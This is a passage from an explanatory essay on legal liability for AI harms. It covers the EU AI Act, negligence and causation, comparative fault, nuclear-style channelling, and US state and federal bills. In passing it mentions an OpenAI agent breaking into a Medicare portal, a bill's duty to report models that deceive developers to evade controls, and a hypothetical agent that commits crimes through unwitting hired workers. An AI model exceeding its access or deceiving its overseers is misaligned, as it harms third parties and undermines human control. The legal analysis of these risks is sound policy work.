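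A provider's duties can also pass to a deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the property company turned its repair assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would take on all the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider would no longer be responsible for the tool as its provider, but would have to hand over information and give technical help unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

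The rule for general-purpose models is cruder. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that retrains someone else's model usually becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A property company that retrains the model on its repair records would use a tiny fraction of that, but it might well introduce a new fault, which the risk-creation view would require it to control. The threshold is easier to administer than a rule based on who introduced which fault, but it is less closely tied to the danger.

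The duties of providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale by then into compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. For now, therefore, the companies that train the models have the clearest duties.

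### Negligence

None of these rules compensates the tenant, so her family would have to sue. The most general claim available is negligence, which would require them to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains how American courts might apply these requirements to AI.

Courts now define the duty of care broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom dispute it. But a passer-by usually has no legal duty to rescue a stranger unless she contributed to the danger, took on the stranger's care, has a special relationship with the stranger, or is required by statute to help. American negligence law therefore fits the risk-creation and undertaking views better than the competence view, because being a strong swimmer doesn't create a legal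 duty to rescue. French and German law punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they easily could, but that duty falls on everyone present.

To decide whether a developer took enough care, a court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for such questions. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

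B < P × L

Suppose a gas test costs $20,000 and would cut the chance of an explosion in the next year from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If an explosion would do $5 million of damage, the test would prevent $40,000 of expected damage, so skipping it is negligent. But if the developer has good evidence that the property company's filter already catches nine out of ten of the same dangerous messages, the test would prevent only $4,000, and the developer could reasonably skip it. Like the earlier calculations about shared harm, the formula includes the precautions others actually take, not those they ought to take.

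The standard is objective. Choi points out that a hobbyist who trains a model has to know what any reasonably careful modeller would know, so she can't plead ignorance of a common technique. But a court wouldn't expect her to use the latest research. Developers' own voluntary standards may also count against them. Kierans and colleagues argue that frameworks such as the one published by NIST, the American standards agency, already carry some legal weight because courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice.

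### The user's part in the harm

The tenant's family must also show that the explosion would not have happened without the developer's negligence, and that the connection between the two wasn't too remote. A developer will often argue that somebody else's later decision broke the connection. As Choi explains, this depends largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the decision. The tenant's decision to relight the flame was highly foreseeable because the assistant told her to do it.

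Malicious users are harder to classify, but courts have sometimes held that a company should have foreseen hijackers. Courts may also find it hard to classify a doctor who makes a mistake while relying on an AI diagnosis. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument against liability if someone else has retrained its model and the new version behaves very differently.

A developer is much less persuasive when it argues that the model itself broke the causal connection by doing something unpredictable. A developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is still responsible if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm. California has made part of this law since January 2026: defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation on other grounds or blame others.

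Criminal law has more trouble here because it usually requires a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that commits a crime by hiring people online for small jobs, none of whom know the whole plan. The user may have given the agent an innocent instruction, and the agent itself can't be guilty of anything. Krook proposes that developers should be criminally liable for public harm even without intent, while users should answer for commonly known risks and for deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards.

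### Dividing the damages

Suppose a jury sets the damages for the gas explosion at $1 million and finds the developer 50 per cent at fault, the property company 30 per cent and the tenant 20 per cent. In most American states, the tenant's family could recover $800,000, because her share of the fault would be deducted. How much each company pays depends on whether they are liable jointly or only for their own shares, which matters if the property company is bankrupt.

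| Rule | Developer pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule, both companies solvent | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint liability, property company bankrupt | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Separate liability, property company bankrupt | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Under joint liability, the family can collect the whole sum from the developer, which can then try to recover $300,000 from the property company. Under separate liability, the family bears the loss if the property company can't pay its share. Some states mix the two rules. California, for example, holds defendants jointly liable for medical bills and lost earnings, but only separately liable for pain and suffering.

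These percentages divide a loss after everyone has failed, not the duty beforehand. A developer found 50 per cent at fault for skipping a test still had a duty to run the whole test. The regulator is also left out of the calculation, because American governments are generally immune from suits over policy decisions such as whether to write a rule. Even if the jury thinks the regulator was as much at fault as anyone, the family can't collect from it.

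### The first cases

American courts have only recently begun to hear injury claims about the models behind today's chatbots. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists several early cases, most of which concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including one for negligence. The judge wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. She also allowed claims against Google, which Garcia said had supplied a component of the product.

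At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless or how to divide the blame between them.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in California. The company replied that November that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission. The strength of this argument about the user's own part in the harm depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, and a company that knows teenagers use its product without permission can foresee that more will. The German ruling against Google over its search summaries went further than these cases because the court found the company liable.

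Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for such claims but wants courts to adapt it. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect, he thinks a jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence of what its engineers did wrong. This would help victims, who rarely know what happened inside the company.

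Developers may also be liable for defective products. A revised European directive will apply to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove carelessness, and if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective. But the directive wouldn't obviously cover the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using it internally and hadn't put it on the market. Ramakrishnan identifies the same gap in American product liability. This gap helps explain why the European liability debate that Jahangir describes now includes harm during testing.

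### Putting the loss on whoever can avoid it cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the cheapest cost avoider pay, whether or not it was careless. That party will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This approach is the legal counterpart of the competence view, though Calabresi was asking who should bear a loss, not who had done wrong.

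In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would spend 5 to remove 60 units of expected harm. The thousand deployers would owe nothing, so none of them would have a financial reason to install the ready-made filter. But the filters together would cost 20 and prevent 40 units of harm, so the developer would gain by paying for them itself or requiring them in its contracts. That works as long as the developer can check what its customers do, which is difficult if it has published the model's weights.

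Choi also worries that making developers pay for harm regardless of fault merely punishes them for selling the product if they don't know how to prevent the harm. If they do know, the rule gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Punishing developers for selling the product will appeal mainly to people who think AI isn't ready for release. Ramakrishnan adds that developers don't collect most of the benefits their models bring to the public, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful releases. A negligence rule partly avoids this problem because the court can weigh those benefits.

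Both kinds of liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks. An internal report about the gas fault might save lives, but would also be the family's best evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks lawsuits can't replace regulation, and government or neutral experts should make sure developers investigate.

### Putting the loss on one operator

Under the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions, by contrast, the operator of a nuclear power station is liable for accidents there regardless of fault, and victims generally can't sue the companies that designed it or supplied its parts. Lawyers call this arrangement, agreed in the early 1960s, channelling. The operator has to carry insurance, and victims know whom to sue. In American law, suppliers can be liable, but the operator's insurance covers them, so the result is similar.

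Liability is usually capped as well. Kierans and colleagues describe the American cap, which Congress set in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 at the most insurance the industry can provide. They point out that a cap limits compensation but not the harm an accident can do. Suppose an accident that would cause $100 billion of damage has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but if liability is capped at $15 billion, the operator can expect to pay only $1.5 million a year. The operator would save money by refusing a precaution that cost $5 million a year and removed the risk. Inspectors therefore have to require precautions that operators would not take because of liability alone.

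Parties that aren't liable have even less reason to worry about victims' claims. A company that supplies a faulty valve may lose customers or its licence, but it usually won't have to compensate people who live near the reactor. In 2010 India made an exception by letting operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign suppliers were reluctant to build reactors there.

Nuclear operators are liable for what intruders do if security was poor, and Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should likewise remain responsible for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. But nuclear law holds the reactor's operator liable, not its designer. A developer that runs its model on its own computers resembles both the operator and the designer. If it publishes the weights and a property company runs a copy, the property company is the closest equivalent to the nuclear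 operator. Copying the nuclear rule exactly could therefore relieve developers of liability for the models they can no longer repair.

### Shielding developers who inform professionals

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's intended behavior and known limitations, and keep this information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

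This would give developers a good reason to disclose faults and professionals a good reason to read about them, but it would weaken the developer's reason to repair a fault once it was disclosed. Suppose a model misreads one type of heart scan in every hundred. The developer could correct the error for $100,000. If it didn't, a thousand hospitals would each have to spend $5,000 on having someone check those scans again, for a total of $5 million. A shield that leaves the hospitals to pay for mistakes encourages the more expensive solution. The hospitals could bargain for the repair together, but the patients who bear the risk wouldn't be involved.

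American drug law has an older and narrower version of this idea. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who decide what to prescribe. But an adequate warning doesn't excuse the company if it made the drug badly. Neither rule would help the developer in the gas case, because there was no professional between the tenant and the assistant.

### American state laws

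California nearly gave developers a general duty of care in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

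California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which is unrelated to Lummis's bill despite the similar name, imposes comparable duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

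These laws turn developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. A company must follow the framework it publishes, so one with a weak framework has much less to do, but large developers can no longer choose to publish nothing. The duties cover only catastrophic risks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count only deaths, serious injuries or property damage that arise from a single incident. A gas fault that killed one tenant at a time in different buildings would fall outside that definition, however many died in total.

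### The federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general safety law for advanced AI, though its members have proposed several. A June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have set federal duties for developers. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three states' laws on the subject. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

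*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals now before Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by two Democrats and a Republican. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently.

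| Proposal | What falls on developers | What falls on government |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Setting up the system of evaluations and blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation, and approval before releasing an advanced model | Deciding whether to approve each model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meeting federal safety standards, admitting government evaluators, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Writing the standards, testing models before internal or external use, and blocking dangerous ones |

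The July version of the FRONTIER Act contained more detail about the independent evaluators. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new official who would license them and set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, with 180 days to write the rules. Developers would also have to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, such as a model deceiving them to get round their controls. PolicyRisk notes that this version gave evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits, except when their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Careless evaluators would therefore face little risk of being sued by victims, so the government would have to deter carelessness by threatening to take away their licences.

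The MONITOR Act would give legal force to an existing practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Trump administration later cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. A developer that ignores the government now risks its displeasure, but under the bill it would be breaking the law.

Government approval could also affect what developers owe victims. American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. But in 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally couldn't bring state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the most rigorous federal review, because the statute ruled out additional state requirements. If Congress wants AI developers to remain liable after approval, writing that into the law would be safer.

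The SAFE AI Act draft would place the heaviest demands on both developers and others. It would let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Companies would find it somewhat easier to slow down, because the same limits would bind their rivals. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". But Hashim and colleagues point out that, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

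### Separate duties, shared losses and excuses

When legislators give developers a different kind of duty from others, it mostly applies before anything has gone wrong. The AI Act requires a model's provider to document how the model was trained and to inform the companies that build on it. A public laboratory that knew as much about the model would not have these duties, so they pass the strict test for being special. Testing the model is easier to assign to someone else. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government employees do much of it, though the developer would still have to give them access.

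After an injury, courts mostly divide the loss. The developer and the property company may have failed at quite different tasks, but a jury assigns each a percentage of the same sum. But one company's fault doesn't necessarily reduce what another owes the victim. Under the revised European directive on defective products, a manufacturer must compensate the victim in full even if a third party's act or omission also contributed to the injury, and can then try to recover some of the money from that party. The victim's own carelessness can reduce what she receives.

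Other people's conduct can excuse a developer in a few situations. A developer may escape liability for harm it couldn't have foreseen, for faults introduced when someone else retrained its model, or, under a law like the RISE Act, for a professional's use of a model whose limits the developer had disclosed. In each case, someone else took on part of the risk or had a fair chance to control it. A regulator's failure to write a rule doesn't excuse a developer, because the duty to take reasonable care applies even without one.

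A defendant usually can't avoid liability by showing that everyone else was careless too. In a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, and its cargo was lost. Most tugs had no receiver either, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer that skipped the gas test could likewise be found negligent even if its rivals skipped it too. It might do better if courts judged developers as they judge doctors, by the established customs of their field. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI while its methods are changing so quickly, and that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. But until such customs exist, developers would largely be setting the standard used to judge their own negligence.
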